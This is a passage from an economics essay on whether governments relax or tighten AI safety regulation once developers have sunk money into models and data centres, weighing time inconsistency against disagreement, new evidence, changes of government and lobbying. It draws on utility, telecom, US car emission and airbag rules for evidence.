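A government can also require a safeguard instead of blocking a model or allowing its release as it is. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 and reduces the expected harm from 8 to 1. Release is worth 11 with the safeguard (14 − 2 − 1) and 6 without it, so the government will require it. The whole project is then worth 1 rather than −4, so the government no longer has a reason to prevent it.

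Money already spent on training a model gives a government no reason to waive a safeguard that works and is quick to add. The government compares the cost of the safeguard with the harm it prevents, and both are the same before and after training.

If the safeguard takes time, the government in the example would rather release the model immediately without it when waiting would cost society more than 5. Delay is expensive for developers because models lose commercial value quickly. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, a competitor could match the delayed model's performance after six months at a little over a quarter of the original cost.

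Society loses most from the wait when the rule holds back every leading developer at once, because customers then have no competitor's model to use. A government is therefore most likely to waive a requirement when nobody has finished developing the safeguard it calls for.

### When sunk money tempts a government to tighten

In the same example, the government can instead be tempted to regulate more strictly than it promised. Suppose the expected harm is only 3, and a safeguard costing the developer 2.5 would eliminate it. Without the safeguard, the developer makes a profit of 2 and builds the model, which leaves society better off by 1. If the developer expects the government to require the safeguard, it expects to lose 0.5 and doesn't build. The government therefore does best by promising not to require it. But once the model exists, requiring the safeguard makes society better off by 0.5,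 and the developer will comply because it still earns 9.5 from release.

This is expropriation after investment, and economists have studied it most closely in industries with expensive equipment that firms can't move. *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackman and Zeckhauser, 1992) analyses utilities such as electricity companies, whose prices a public regulator sets. In its numerical example, a plant costs 700 to build and each unit of output costs another 10. The company breaks even at a price of about 18.6, which leaves consumers with a benefit of 3,313. Once the plant exists, the regulator can cut the price to 10. Consumers' benefit then rises to 4,050, and the company loses its 700.

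If the regulator breaks its promise and cuts the price, consumers gain 737 but society gains only 37. A regulator who cares equally about the company and its customers is therefore only slightly tempted to do so, while the temptation is strong for one who answers to angry customers. If the company foresees the price cut, it doesn't build, and everyone gets nothing. Consumers would then be better off with a regulator who favoured the industry and let the company charge a monopoly price.

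American regulators refused to let utilities recover some of their spending. Blackman and Zeckhauser cite a 1987 estimate that these refusals had cost the owners of nuclear plants $2–3 billion and were expected to cost them $5–6 billion in total. The higher figure was about 6 percent of what utilities invested in nuclear plants between 1974 and 1987. Regulators typically ruled that the spending had been imprudent, and some of it may well have been, so the total doesn't measure expropriation alone.

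Blackman and Zeckhauser argue that regulators have refrained from taking the value of existing plants mainly because doing so makes it harder to get new ones built. This restraint was weak by the 1980s, when many utilities had overestimated demand and had enough spare capacity to go several years without building. It is also weaker when investments are large and infrequent. A regulator gains more by taking the value of a billion-dollar nuclear plant than that of a small turbine, and can go longer before it needs another one built.

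Telecoms provide statistical evidence. In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, Grajek and Röller (2012) studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 European Union countries from 1997 to 2006. They scored each country from 0 to 1 by how many of five rules it had requiring established operators to open their networks to competitors. When established operators built more infrastructure, regulators tended to make access easier for competitors. They estimate that doubling the infrastructure raised the score by about 0.11. Investment by new entrants had no detectable effect on the rules.

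Stricter access rules also reduced investment by the established operators. Grajek and Röller call the combination of these effects a commitment problem, but their evidence has weaknesses. Their method relies on variables that predict operators' infrastructure independently of regulation, and the variables they used did so only moderately well. Regulators may also have been responding to a widening gap between established operators and entrants, which would be a reason to promote competition even if no network costs were sunk. Deutsche Telekom, which had an interest in lighter regulation, funded the work.

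A firm's sunk investment can lead a government to relax or tighten a rule, depending mainly on whether the rule would stop people from using what the firm has built. Blocking a finished model wastes everything it could still provide, which favours leniency. But if the firm will keep operating anyway, the government can demand lower prices, higher taxes or more safeguards without losing the service. At the same data centre, a government might waive a security upgrade that would close the site for a year but demand an equally expensive one that the owner could install without interrupting work.

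The damage from expropriation depends on whether the investment was worth making. Society loses if fear of tighter rules later deters developers from building models with an expected harm of 3, but if the expected harm is 8, the same fear prevents a bad project.

### Data centres and single training runs

Most of the capability investment recorded in economic statistics is in data centres and their equipment. According to Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, American spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings was 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, up from about $97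 billion in 2020. He expects the total to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their operating cash flow for the first time.

The companies have promised to spend much more. In *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, Stanciuc (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of their future commitments, which includes $1.3 trillion in leases that have not started. Some of the total is unrelated to data centres.

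A commitment of this kind can be a sunk cost for the company but not for society. A company that has signed a 30-year lease may owe the rent whatever the government decides, but if nobody has yet poured the concrete or made the chips, a strict rule could still save those resources. A government that counts only society's costs should therefore treat the unbuilt part as still avoidable, while one that worries about the companies' solvency will treat it as already spent.

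The owner of a finished data centre can still recover some of its cost. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. The owner could move or sell the equipment if a rule affected only that site or developer. If a rule affected the whole industry, there would be few buyers, and most of the money would be lost.

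A training run costs much less than a data centre, but a larger share of the money is sunk. If the government blocks the resulting model, the developer may recover little beyond what it learned, whereas the data centre can still train or run other models. In the worked example, C is therefore the cost of the training run when the government is deciding about one model, and it includes the cost of the data centres only if the rule would leave them idle. Because the tempting range has width C, a limit on a single release should be easier to keep than a rule that would halt the use of all the most capable models.

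Training runs also resemble the small, repeated investments that Blackman and Zeckhauser say help regulators keep their promises. A government that blocks one model loses the use of it but shows developers what to expect before they train the next one. That effect on developers could be worth more than the blocked model.

A trained model is harder to expropriate than a power plant because its owner can copy it to another country. Blackman and Zeckhauser considered making plants mobile so that utilities could leave if a regulator broke a promise, but judged this far too expensive. Moving a model costs very little. Its customers don't move with it, though, so a government with a large market can still impose new terms on anyone who wants to sell there.

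For now, governments that want more data centres have a strong reason not to scare off investors. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. If construction slows and leaves spare capacity, as happened with electricity, governments will have less reason to hold back, so expropriation is more likely after the boom than during it.

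### Growth, jobs and financial exposure

A government might also be lenient because so much of the economy now depends on AI spending. Columbia Business School quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as saying, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers."

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) finds a much smaller effect, using the economic model that the US Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre investment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but this extra investment had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Most of the difference is due to imports, since about three quarters of the extra investment was spent on them. Higher interest rates also held back other investment, such as housing.

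Furman finds that the rise in share prices during the boom matters more than the construction. He estimates that together they raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. That would be unwelcome before an election, but Furman calls it "nothing resembling a recession". He stresses that this comes from one model, and he leaves out any productivity gains from AI. Even so, his estimate is a better guide to what a government has at stake than the headline spending, because it accounts for imports and for what the economy would have done instead.

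A stock market crash could do more damage. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) cites Federal Reserve data showing that American households' shareholdings, across all industries, rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) estimates that if the main American share index fell by 25, 35 or 50 percent, households would cut their spending by a large amount by historical standards. These scenarios start from a change in investors' mood, however, and there is no sign that a safety rule of the kind now in force could cause a fall of that size.

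Share prices reflect expected profits rather than past costs, so they aren't sunk investment in the usual sense. But people who buy shares at prices that depend on lenient rules are in a similar position to the settlers on the flood plain. If investors had believed in a strict rule from the start, prices would have risen less, and enforcing the rule would have cost shareholders less.

Company borrowing adds to the exposure. *Financing the AI boom*, published in January 2026 by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate" and expected AI companies to rely more on debt, especially from private lenders. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh was describing a chain of leases, joint ventures and loans that makes it hard to see who would bear the losses. Finance ministries that can't tell where the losses would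 fall have a reason to avoid putting the system under strain, even if the true risk is modest.

How much of this investment a rule puts at risk depends on what the rule requires. Requiring developers to publish a safety framework or report an incident barely affects the value of a data centre. Blocking one model would hurt its developer, but others could use the computing capacity. A rule would put more at risk if it held back the most capable models from several developers at once, or if investors took one blocked release as a sign that others would follow.

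The stake also differs between countries. A government whose citizens own the shares and whose banks made the loans has more to lose from strict enforcement than one that mainly buys AI services from abroad. The second government has less reason to relax a rule, and more reason to tighten it because foreign investors would bear most of the cost. It would still hesitate to tighten the rule if its own businesses depended on a model that the developer might withdraw from its market.

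## Disagreement, new information, new governments and lobbying as other explanations

A government can relax a safety rule without any time inconsistency. The officials in charge may have thought the rule wrong from the start, or new evidence may have changed which rule is best. An election may have brought in a government with different aims, or the industry may have become powerful enough to get the rule relaxed.

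Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2009), in *Implementing Long-Term Climate Policy*, drew similar distinctions for climate targets. They separate time inconsistency, which would be a problem even for a single world government, from domestic politics, which includes changes of government and resistance from organised losers. They don't count revising a plan because of new information as a failure. But they use "time inconsistency" more loosely than Kydland and Prescott. One of their examples is a person who believes in an exercise programme but skips a session to avoid the snow, even though nobody made an earlier decision because they expected the person to skip. They also include later crises that compete for money, which are changes in circumstances. Under such a loose definition, almost any relaxation of an AI rule would count as time inconsistency.

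### Officials who opposed the rule from the start

Laws are often compromises. Some legislators vote for a safety rule they dislike because it comes in a package with things they want, and others vote against it and lose. If either group later controls the timetable or the enforcement budget, it may well relax the rule. It would have done so even if no company had spent money on AI, so sunk investment doesn't explain the change.

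Even the pioneers of AI disagree about its dangers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the threats AI might pose to humanity, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton dismiss these concerns as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

Suppose legislators who agree with Hinton require developers to get approval before they release a model, and a minister who agrees with LeCun later approves one the legislators would have blocked. In the earlier example of a model that costs 10 to build and brings benefits of 14, the legislators might put the expected harm at 8 and the minister at 2. The minister thinks the model was worth building as well as releasing, and would have said the same before anyone invested.

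Guerreiro and colleagues study disagreement between a regulator and a developer. In their model, the developer has a finished AI system that may harm people who don't use it. The developer can release the system to everyone straight away, or test it on a limited group before deciding whether to release it more widely. The developer bears little of the harm and expects less of it than the regulator does.

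Economists usually recommend taxing a company for the damage it causes. This works in the model if the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects a small tax bill and releases the system too widely. The regulator can't correct for this by adjusting the tax to each developer's beliefs, because it can't observe them and a developer asked about them would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

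When the expected harm is high, the best policy in the model is instead to cap how many people may use the system in the first period. In the second period, the regulator looks at the results and either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Even the least optimistic developer wants at least as many test users as the cap allows, so every developer tests on exactly that number. The best cap rises with the value of the results for the second decision and falls with the expected harm from each extra test user. As a real example, Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the model Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

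The regulator in this model never wants to depart from its plan. Guerreiro and colleagues solve the model "without commitment", so the regulator chooses the second-period policy only when that period arrives, and society still gets the best possible outcome. The cap determines how many people the developer tests on, so a small change in the policy the developer expects later doesn't affect that number (in Kydland and Prescott's notation, ∂X₁/∂π₂ is zero). The regulator also uses the same standard in the second period as it would have set in the first, which is to release the system if its benefits exceed its expected harms given the test results.

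However, the developer has already designed the system when the model begins. If the developer first had to decide whether to spend a large sum on building it, the regulator could again be tempted to approve a system that wasn't worth building. Disagreement and uncertainty don't produce time inconsistency on their own, but a testing rule for very expensive AI systems could still be time-inconsistent.

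### Evidence that changes which rule is best

New evidence can justify lifting a strict rule that was right when it was made. Suppose a government restricts access to models that score highly on biology tests because it fears they would help amateurs make weapons. Laboratory trials then show that people with access to these models do no better than people without it. If the government lifts the restriction, it is doing what it would have chosen at the outset for that result. A contingent rule would have stated in advance that the restriction would end if trials came out this way.

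Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out what such a plan could look like for a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the sectors using it at that point will be unable to switch back. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will eventually come, and λ the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. While nothing goes wrong, μ falls:

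dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical illustration, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, which means that a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40.

The best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when the new technology improves faster, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. Most of its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The number of years depends heavily on assumptions, including that a disaster would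 do damage worth one to five times a sector's output.

Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. The government can correct this with a tax on using the technology, which for each sector is:

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q/(ρ − g)

Here η is the probability that the sector can't switch back, δ − γ is the part of the damage that the company doesn't bear, Q is the quality of the new technology, g is the rate at which Q grows, and ρ is the discount rate. The tax changes at a rate of g − λ(1 − μ) a year. In the illustration, it at first falls by about 1.4 percent a year with the slower technology and 0.2 percent with the faster one. A newspaper might report each cut as deregulation, even though the government planned it from the beginning.

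Before a disaster, the government has no reason to abandon this plan. Companies in the model can switch between technologies at no cost, so they have no sunk investment for a later government to protect or exploit. But Acemoglu and Lensman remark in a footnote that taxes companies pay only after a disaster "may not be credible", because companies that can stop using the technology will already have stopped and the rest can't. Expecting the tax would make companies more careful beforehand. Once the disaster has happened, though, collecting it would change nobody's choice of technology, so a government might well waive it for struggling companies.

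Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by use. In his model, each unit of use brings a benefit b. The technology is harmful with probability μ, in which case each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of people who use the technology.

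Suppose that b = 1, d = 4 and μ is 30 percent, and that the two periods matter equally. Releasing the technology to everyone has an expected payoff of −0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4). But the release reveals whether the technology is harmful, so the government can then withdraw a harmful one and keep a safe one. The expected payoff in the second period is therefore 0.7 (0.7 × 1), and the total is 0.5. The government should release the technology to everyone despite the expected first-period loss.

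If the government can't undo a release, releasing the technology to everyone has an expected loss of 0.4 over the two periods, and the best choice is to release it to nobody. If μ is 20 percent, the best plan is to release it to about two thirds of users and to the rest only if no harm appears.

Learning by use therefore favours a faster release when the government can reverse it. When it can't, an optimistic government should slow down, while a moderately pessimistic one may still want a small release to learn from it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar case for early release in an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, saying that the only way to address the risks is "to ship product and learn". OpenAI profits from releasing its products, so a regulator needs independent evidence that it could reverse a release.

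In Gans's model, too, the government follows its own plan. Gans first works out what the government will want in the second period, then chooses the best first-period release with that in mind. A government that releases an AI model and later withdraws it, or restricts one and later opens it up, isn't being inconsistent. But time inconsistency can't arise in Gans's model, because nobody in it decides what to build based on expected policy. The model helps identify relaxations that good planning would produce, but it can't show that relaxations are usually of this kind.

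Some AI policy proposals leave room for learning by design. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build up expertise, testing capacity and reporting requirements now and regulate more heavily only if the need becomes clear. They also want legal definitions that officials can update more quickly than a statute.

### A new government with other aims

Kydland and Prescott say that a change of administration may change the social objective, and that this affects what people do immediately because they revise their expectations about future policy. A developer that expects the opposition to win the next election and scrap a rule may therefore put off preparing for it, just as it would if it expected the present government to give in. When the new government scraps the rule, both the low safety spending and the relaxation look like time inconsistency, even though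 the old government would have kept the rule.

In the best-known AI case, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Trump had campaigned against the order, so there is no need to suppose that developers' spending changed his mind.

A change of government doesn't always rule out time inconsistency, though. In *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, Harstad and Kessler model policymakers who want future environmental policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while in office. As a result, more countries sign environmental agreements, especially where politics is unstable and polarised.

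The same could happen to an AI rule. A party might sincerely support strict testing while in opposition, then waive it in government because the economic benefits of a new model would arrive during its own term. If its rival behaves the same way, every government relaxes a rule that both parties want for the future. A new government's record in opposition helps to distinguish this pattern from ordinary disagreement. If it opposed the rule before taking office, it has different aims from its predecessor, but if it supported the rule and changed its mind after taking office, time inconsistency remains a possible explanation.

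### An industry that gains political power

New technologies are easiest to control before anyone knows what harm they will do. By the time the harm is clear, control has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem about half a century ago, and Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* applies it to AI.

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes regulation as a race and gives a political reason why control becomes harder. Like Gans, he assumes that a policymaker learns about a technology mostly by seeing it in use, so she has to let the industry grow to find out how to regulate it. But as the industry grows, it gains political power. By the time the policymaker knows which rule is best, she may no longer be able to impose it.

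The industry's power doesn't depend only on its size. Callander lists four things that matter:

- how many votes depend on the industry and its suppliers
- how sympathetic the public is to its message
- how much money it has
- whether its supporters live where their votes count most

A developer with a few thousand employees in one city might be rich but weak on the last of these. An industry with data centres in many electoral districts would be stronger. Callander cites cryptocurrency as a warning, because its companies became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

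Gans considers releases that a government can always reverse and releases that it can never reverse. In Callander's account, the chance of reversing a release falls as the industry grows. Suppose, in the example with μ at 30 percent, that the government releases the technology to everyone. If it then discovers that the technology is harmful, there is a probability q that the industry is strong enough to block a withdrawal. Society would lose 3 in the second period (4 − 1) if the withdrawal were blocked, so the plan is worth 0.5 − 0.9q instead of 0.5. If q is more than about 56 percent, the government would do better not to release the technology at all. A smaller first release might be better still because, although it would reveal less, it would leave the industry weaker.

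The industry may not act as a single group. Callander expects the first companies in the market to lobby for standards that suit their own technology and hold back rivals that use a different one. Lobbying can therefore preserve or tighten a rule that established companies can meet more easily than newcomers.

Lobbying can also begin before anyone has invested much. Hovi and colleagues argue that measures are hardest to adopt and carry out when they impose costs on a few industries and spread the benefits thinly over everyone else. Those few industries can organise more easily, and people react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain. Safety rules for frontier AI fit this description, because a handful of developers pay for a reduction in risk that benefits the whole public. Such rules would be politically fragile even if no company had sunk any money.

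Research on climate policy has been moving towards explanations of this kind. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviews 72 articles published since 2009. Time inconsistency remains a major theme, but researchers now pay less attention to cooperation between countries and more to conflicts within them over who gains and loses. AI policy has no comparable body of evidence yet. Callander's chapter is an argument about what to expect and doesn't measure how much political power AI companies have gained.

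### Whether losing the race counts as time inconsistency

Relaxing a rule to win votes is arguably still a case of time inconsistency. Suppose that officials want above all to be re-elected, and that this never changes. While the industry is small, they win votes by announcing a strict rule. Once companies have built data centres and hired staff, officials win more votes by relaxing it. The reversal results from investments that companies made partly because they foresaw it. Kydland and Prescott's model has the same structure, with social welfare in place of votes.

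Some of the industry's influence also reflects interests that a public-spirited government would consider anyway. If keeping a model off the market would put thousands of people out of work, their loss is part of the social cost of enforcing the rule. A lobbyist who points this out is making the sunk-investment argument, which officials might have reached on their own.

But Callander's policymaker still wants to regulate a technology after she learns that it is harmful, and the industry stops her. Time inconsistency would require her preference to change, and she has only lost the power to act on it. If the officials care about votes instead, their preferences do change, but the rule they announced may never have been the best one for society.

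The two explanations also lead to different predictions about very dangerous models. A government has no reason of its own to allow the release of a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, however much the model cost to build, but a powerful enough industry could still get it released.

Lobbying therefore seems better treated as a separate explanation, though it often occurs alongside time inconsistency. Whether relaxing a rule counts as time inconsistency should depend on whether officials who kept their original aims would still have wanted to relax it without pressure from the industry. The distinction matters for policy because a rule that binds well-meaning officials may not survive if the industry can get the legislature to repeal it.

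### Five tests

These questions help to tell the explanations apart when a government relaxes a rule:

1. Are the decision-makers and their aims the same? Votes and speeches from the time of the announcement show who wanted the rule.
2. Is there no new information? If there is some, would the government have wanted to respond to it in this way when it announced the rule?
3. Were firms' irreversible choices what changed? They may have sunk money into capability, or failed to make safety investments in time.
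4. Did firms expect relaxation and act on it? Budgets, building plans and contracts are better evidence than public statements.
5. Does the government still want the rule for firms that have yet to invest? On the flood plain, a government that builds levees for existing houses would still like to keep people from building on the next plain.

Time inconsistency predicts that the answer to every question is yes. The other explanations predict different patterns:

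| Explanation | Same people and aims? | No new information? | Firms' irreversible choices changed? | Firms expected relaxation? | Rule still wanted for new investment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreement | No, opponents of the rule now control it | Yes | Not necessarily | Only if they expected the opponents to take control | No |
| Learning | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Only if they guessed what the evidence would show | No, unless the evidence concerns only existing models |
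| New government | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Only if they expected the election result | No |
| Lobbying | Yes, but under more pressure | Yes | Often, because the industry has grown | Often, if they were counting on their influence | Sometimes, for example if established firms want it to apply to rivals |

If a government tightens a rule instead, the fourth question is whether firms invested less because they feared this. The fifth is whether the government would still promise lenient treatment to firms that have not yet invested.

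### Where the tests cannot decide

There is always new information about AI, so a government that relaxes a rule can nearly always point to some. Evidence that the danger is smaller than people thought changes the best rule for everyone, including firms that have yet to invest. Evidence that compliance is expensive is harder to interpret, because firms that didn't prepare will find it expensive. Officials may then think they have learned something about the technology when they have mainly learned that the firms weren't ready.

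Sunk investment and political power also tend to grow together. When a company spends billions on data centres, the government has more to lose from strict enforcement, and the company gains more influence over the government. Looking at which duties the government relaxes may help separate the two effects. Sunk investment gives a government little reason to drop duties that companies can still meet cheaply after they have invested, such as reporting incidents. An industry that dislikes disclosure might lobby against those duties too. If a government drops both cheap and expensive duties, lobbying or disagreement is the more likely explanation.

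Firms' expectations are hard to observe, and knowing that a firm expected the rule to fail doesn't explain why it did. A developer that expects a new government to drop the rule prepares as little as one that expects the present government to give in. Heavy activity before a deadline can even be a sign that firms expect the rule to take effect. Sprinz and Tørstad describe a possible effect in climate policy called the Green Paradox, in which fossil fuel producers extract more now because they expect stricter rules later. Developers might similarly hurry to release models before a rule takes effect.

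Time inconsistency and lobbying could each explain an exemption for existing models. The exemption seems to fit time inconsistency well, because the government relaxes the rule for sunk investments and keeps it for new ones. But established developers would also lobby for an exemption that left the rule binding only their rivals. Much of the new investment in frontier AI comes from the same few companies, so the fifth test has to cover their next models and data centres as well as new firms.

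Delays are especially hard to interpret. A government that moves a deadline back by a year may still want the rule to apply to later investment, or it may be abandoning the rule in stages. Its actions at the next deadline are better evidence of its intentions than its explanation for the first delay.

More than one explanation can also be true at once. A new government that dislikes a rule may repeal it before the old government would have been tempted to. The first test then shows that time inconsistency isn't needed to explain the repeal, but it doesn't show whether the old government would have kept the rule.

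## What US car emission, airbag and fuel economy rules showed

American car rules of the 1970s and 1980s provide some of the best evidence on whether governments abandon rules that firms haven't prepared for. The rules required investment years in advance, and the hearings and lawsuits that followed revealed what individual companies had done. The government relaxed its exhaust emission limits, airbag requirement and fuel economy standard. Even so, most new cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, by the original deadline for the emission limits, but airbags became common about 15 years late.

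### A 90 percent cut in five years

At the end of 1970, Congress required carmakers to reduce hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The National Academies' *Co-evolution of Technology and Emissions Standards* calls this a "technology-forcing" standard, meaning firms could meet it only with technology that was not yet ready for widespread commercial use.

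Congress had reason to doubt carmakers' claims about what they could do. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Timeline* of air quality policy, the major companies said in March 1964 that they couldn't meet a California standard until 1967. Three months later, independent manufacturers had devices that met it, and California set the deadline at 1966. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the carmakers of colluding to keep clean technology off the market. They settled that year, so no court decided whether they had held back together, as firms do in Gersbach and Glazer's model.

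In the 1970 law, Congress made the 1975 limits a contingent rule. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend them for one year only, and only if it found that a suspension was essential to the public interest or public health, that the companies had made "all good faith efforts", and that effective technology was not available. A National Academy of Sciences study also had to be consistent with that last finding.

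William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused to suspend the emission standard in May 1972. The carmakers appealed, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the D.C. Circuit told him to reconsider. The law let the EPA block sales of cars that failed the standard. The judges thought this power would "undoubtedly never be exercised" against the whole industry, because about one American job in seven depended on car production.

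One EPA official had argued for refusing the suspension and relaxing the limits later if nobody could meet them. The judges objected that this would hurt whichever company had prepared best. They expected a late relaxation to match what the slowest of the three big carmakers could achieve. The leader, which they thought was Ford, would then have tooled up for a stricter standard than it needed to meet. Its cars would also be less attractive to customers, because emission controls made cars perform worse.

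Ruckelshaus held new hearings and granted the suspension in April 1973, with interim limits for 1975.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim national limit for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim California limit for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Ruckelshaus's reasons appear in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). He believed that converters worked, but nobody had mass-produced them for cars, and fitting them to some ten million cars in one year might halt assembly lines. He was inclined to discount such warnings from carmakers, who wanted a delay, but gave weight to the same warnings from two of their suppliers, who stood to lose sales if he granted one. As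 a compromise, he required converters on cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, so that every company would learn to make them.

The 1973 delay therefore came more from doubts about feasibility than from a lack of investment. Ruckelshaus found that the companies had made the long-term commitments needed so far to put converters on all their 1975 cars, but he criticised them for neglecting other engines. Honda's new engine met the original limits easily. He thought large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met them too if American companies had started work on such engines early in 1971, though he acknowledged that he was judging with hindsight.

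### Chrysler and the good-faith test

Some carmakers were more prepared than others to meet the original emission limits. EPA staff estimated that General Motors could be confident of meeting them for 93 percent of its sales, Ford for 55 percent, American Motors for 26 percent and Chrysler for none.

Since the law passed, Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control each year as General Motors or Ford, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. It had also passed over the leading maker of the type of catalyst it wanted for a company with little experience of that type, largely because of a price difference of about $5 a car. Ruckelshaus examined six volumes of company documents and concluded that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save money.

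He nevertheless accepted, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had met the good-faith requirement, because a finding of bad faith could force the company to close in 1975, which would hurt its workers, suppliers and the public. An official who wanted the rule thus excused an unprepared firm because enforcing it against that firm would have done too much damage. This is the closest the emissions case comes to time inconsistency.

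It is less certain that Chrysler had counted on this. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, suggest that Chrysler may not have invested in research because it believed regulators would not enforce the law, according to a summary by Köhler and colleagues quoted in the blog post *Regulator credibility*. Gerard and Lave's reason is that Congress had left the EPA with few options. An agency will often excuse a company if the only alternative is to shut it down. Chrysler also missed the standard by a wide margin, which fits Kleit's prediction that firms hoping for relief won't come close to complying.

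But Chrysler was also smaller than its two rivals. Relative to market share, it spent about as much on emissions research as American Motors, and Ruckelshaus wondered whether carmakers below a certain size couldn't afford more. Although he had the power to demand internal documents, he could not establish whether Chrysler had been unwilling or unable to do better.

### Most cars got converters on time

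Under the relaxed limits, far more new cars had catalytic converters than Ruckelshaus had expected. Time reported in April 1973 that he expected 10 percent of 1975 cars sold outside California to need converters, which would be roughly a fifth of all new cars with California included. The share of new cars with catalysts rose from zero in 1974 to about 83 percent in 1975, according to figures in the National Academies volume.

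Converters spread despite the year's suspension, perhaps because the companies had already invested so much in them that it made sense to use them. Converters also had some value to customers, since the controls they replaced had made cars less pleasant to drive and less economical. Alternatively, the interim limits may have been tougher than the EPA thought. Henry Ford II said at the time that his company probably couldn't meet them across its range without putting converters on most of its cars.

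The full limits took much longer. In June 1975, President Gerald Ford asked Congress to extend the existing standards from 1977 until 1981 (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). A White House fact sheet (1975) cited recently recognised health risks from converters and the chance to improve fuel economy. The health concern was that cars with converters might emit sulfuric acid mist. In his message to Congress, Ford said he had learned of this possible hazard after making an earlier proposal in January.

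In 1977 Congress amended the law to delay the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the other two until 1981, and it loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. According to an EPA fact sheet, Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit because carmakers asked it to. New cars first met the amended limits in 1981, when more than two thirds of them had three-way catalysts, which also remove nitrogen oxides.

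New information and politics both contributed to these later delays. The health worry was new, and fuel economy mattered more after the 1973 oil crisis. Ruckelshaus had also said in 1973 that new medical evidence showed the nitrogen oxide limit was unreasonably strict. But the carmakers had wanted weaker limits from the start and would have welcomed any respectable reason for getting them.

### Airbags

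The airbag rule began at almost the same time and applied to the same companies. In 1970, federal safety regulators ordered carmakers to install "passive" protection, which works without the people in the car doing anything. The deadline was July 1973 for front seats and July 1974 for all seats. Officials had made clear that they had airbags in mind.

General Motors did invest in airbags. It tested them in 1,000 Chevrolets, ordered 100,000 sensor systems from a supplier and offered airbags as an option on some 1974 models (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, in *Innovation and Technology Policy*). Ford preferred an interlock, which kept a car from starting until the occupants had buckled up. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had accepted interlocks as an alternative in 1971.

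General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags, stopped offering them in 1977 and joined the other companies in opposing the airbag rule. Because it had already invested in airbags, it stood to gain from a strict rule that forced every rival to match its work. Without such a rule, it was selling an expensive extra that few buyers wanted.

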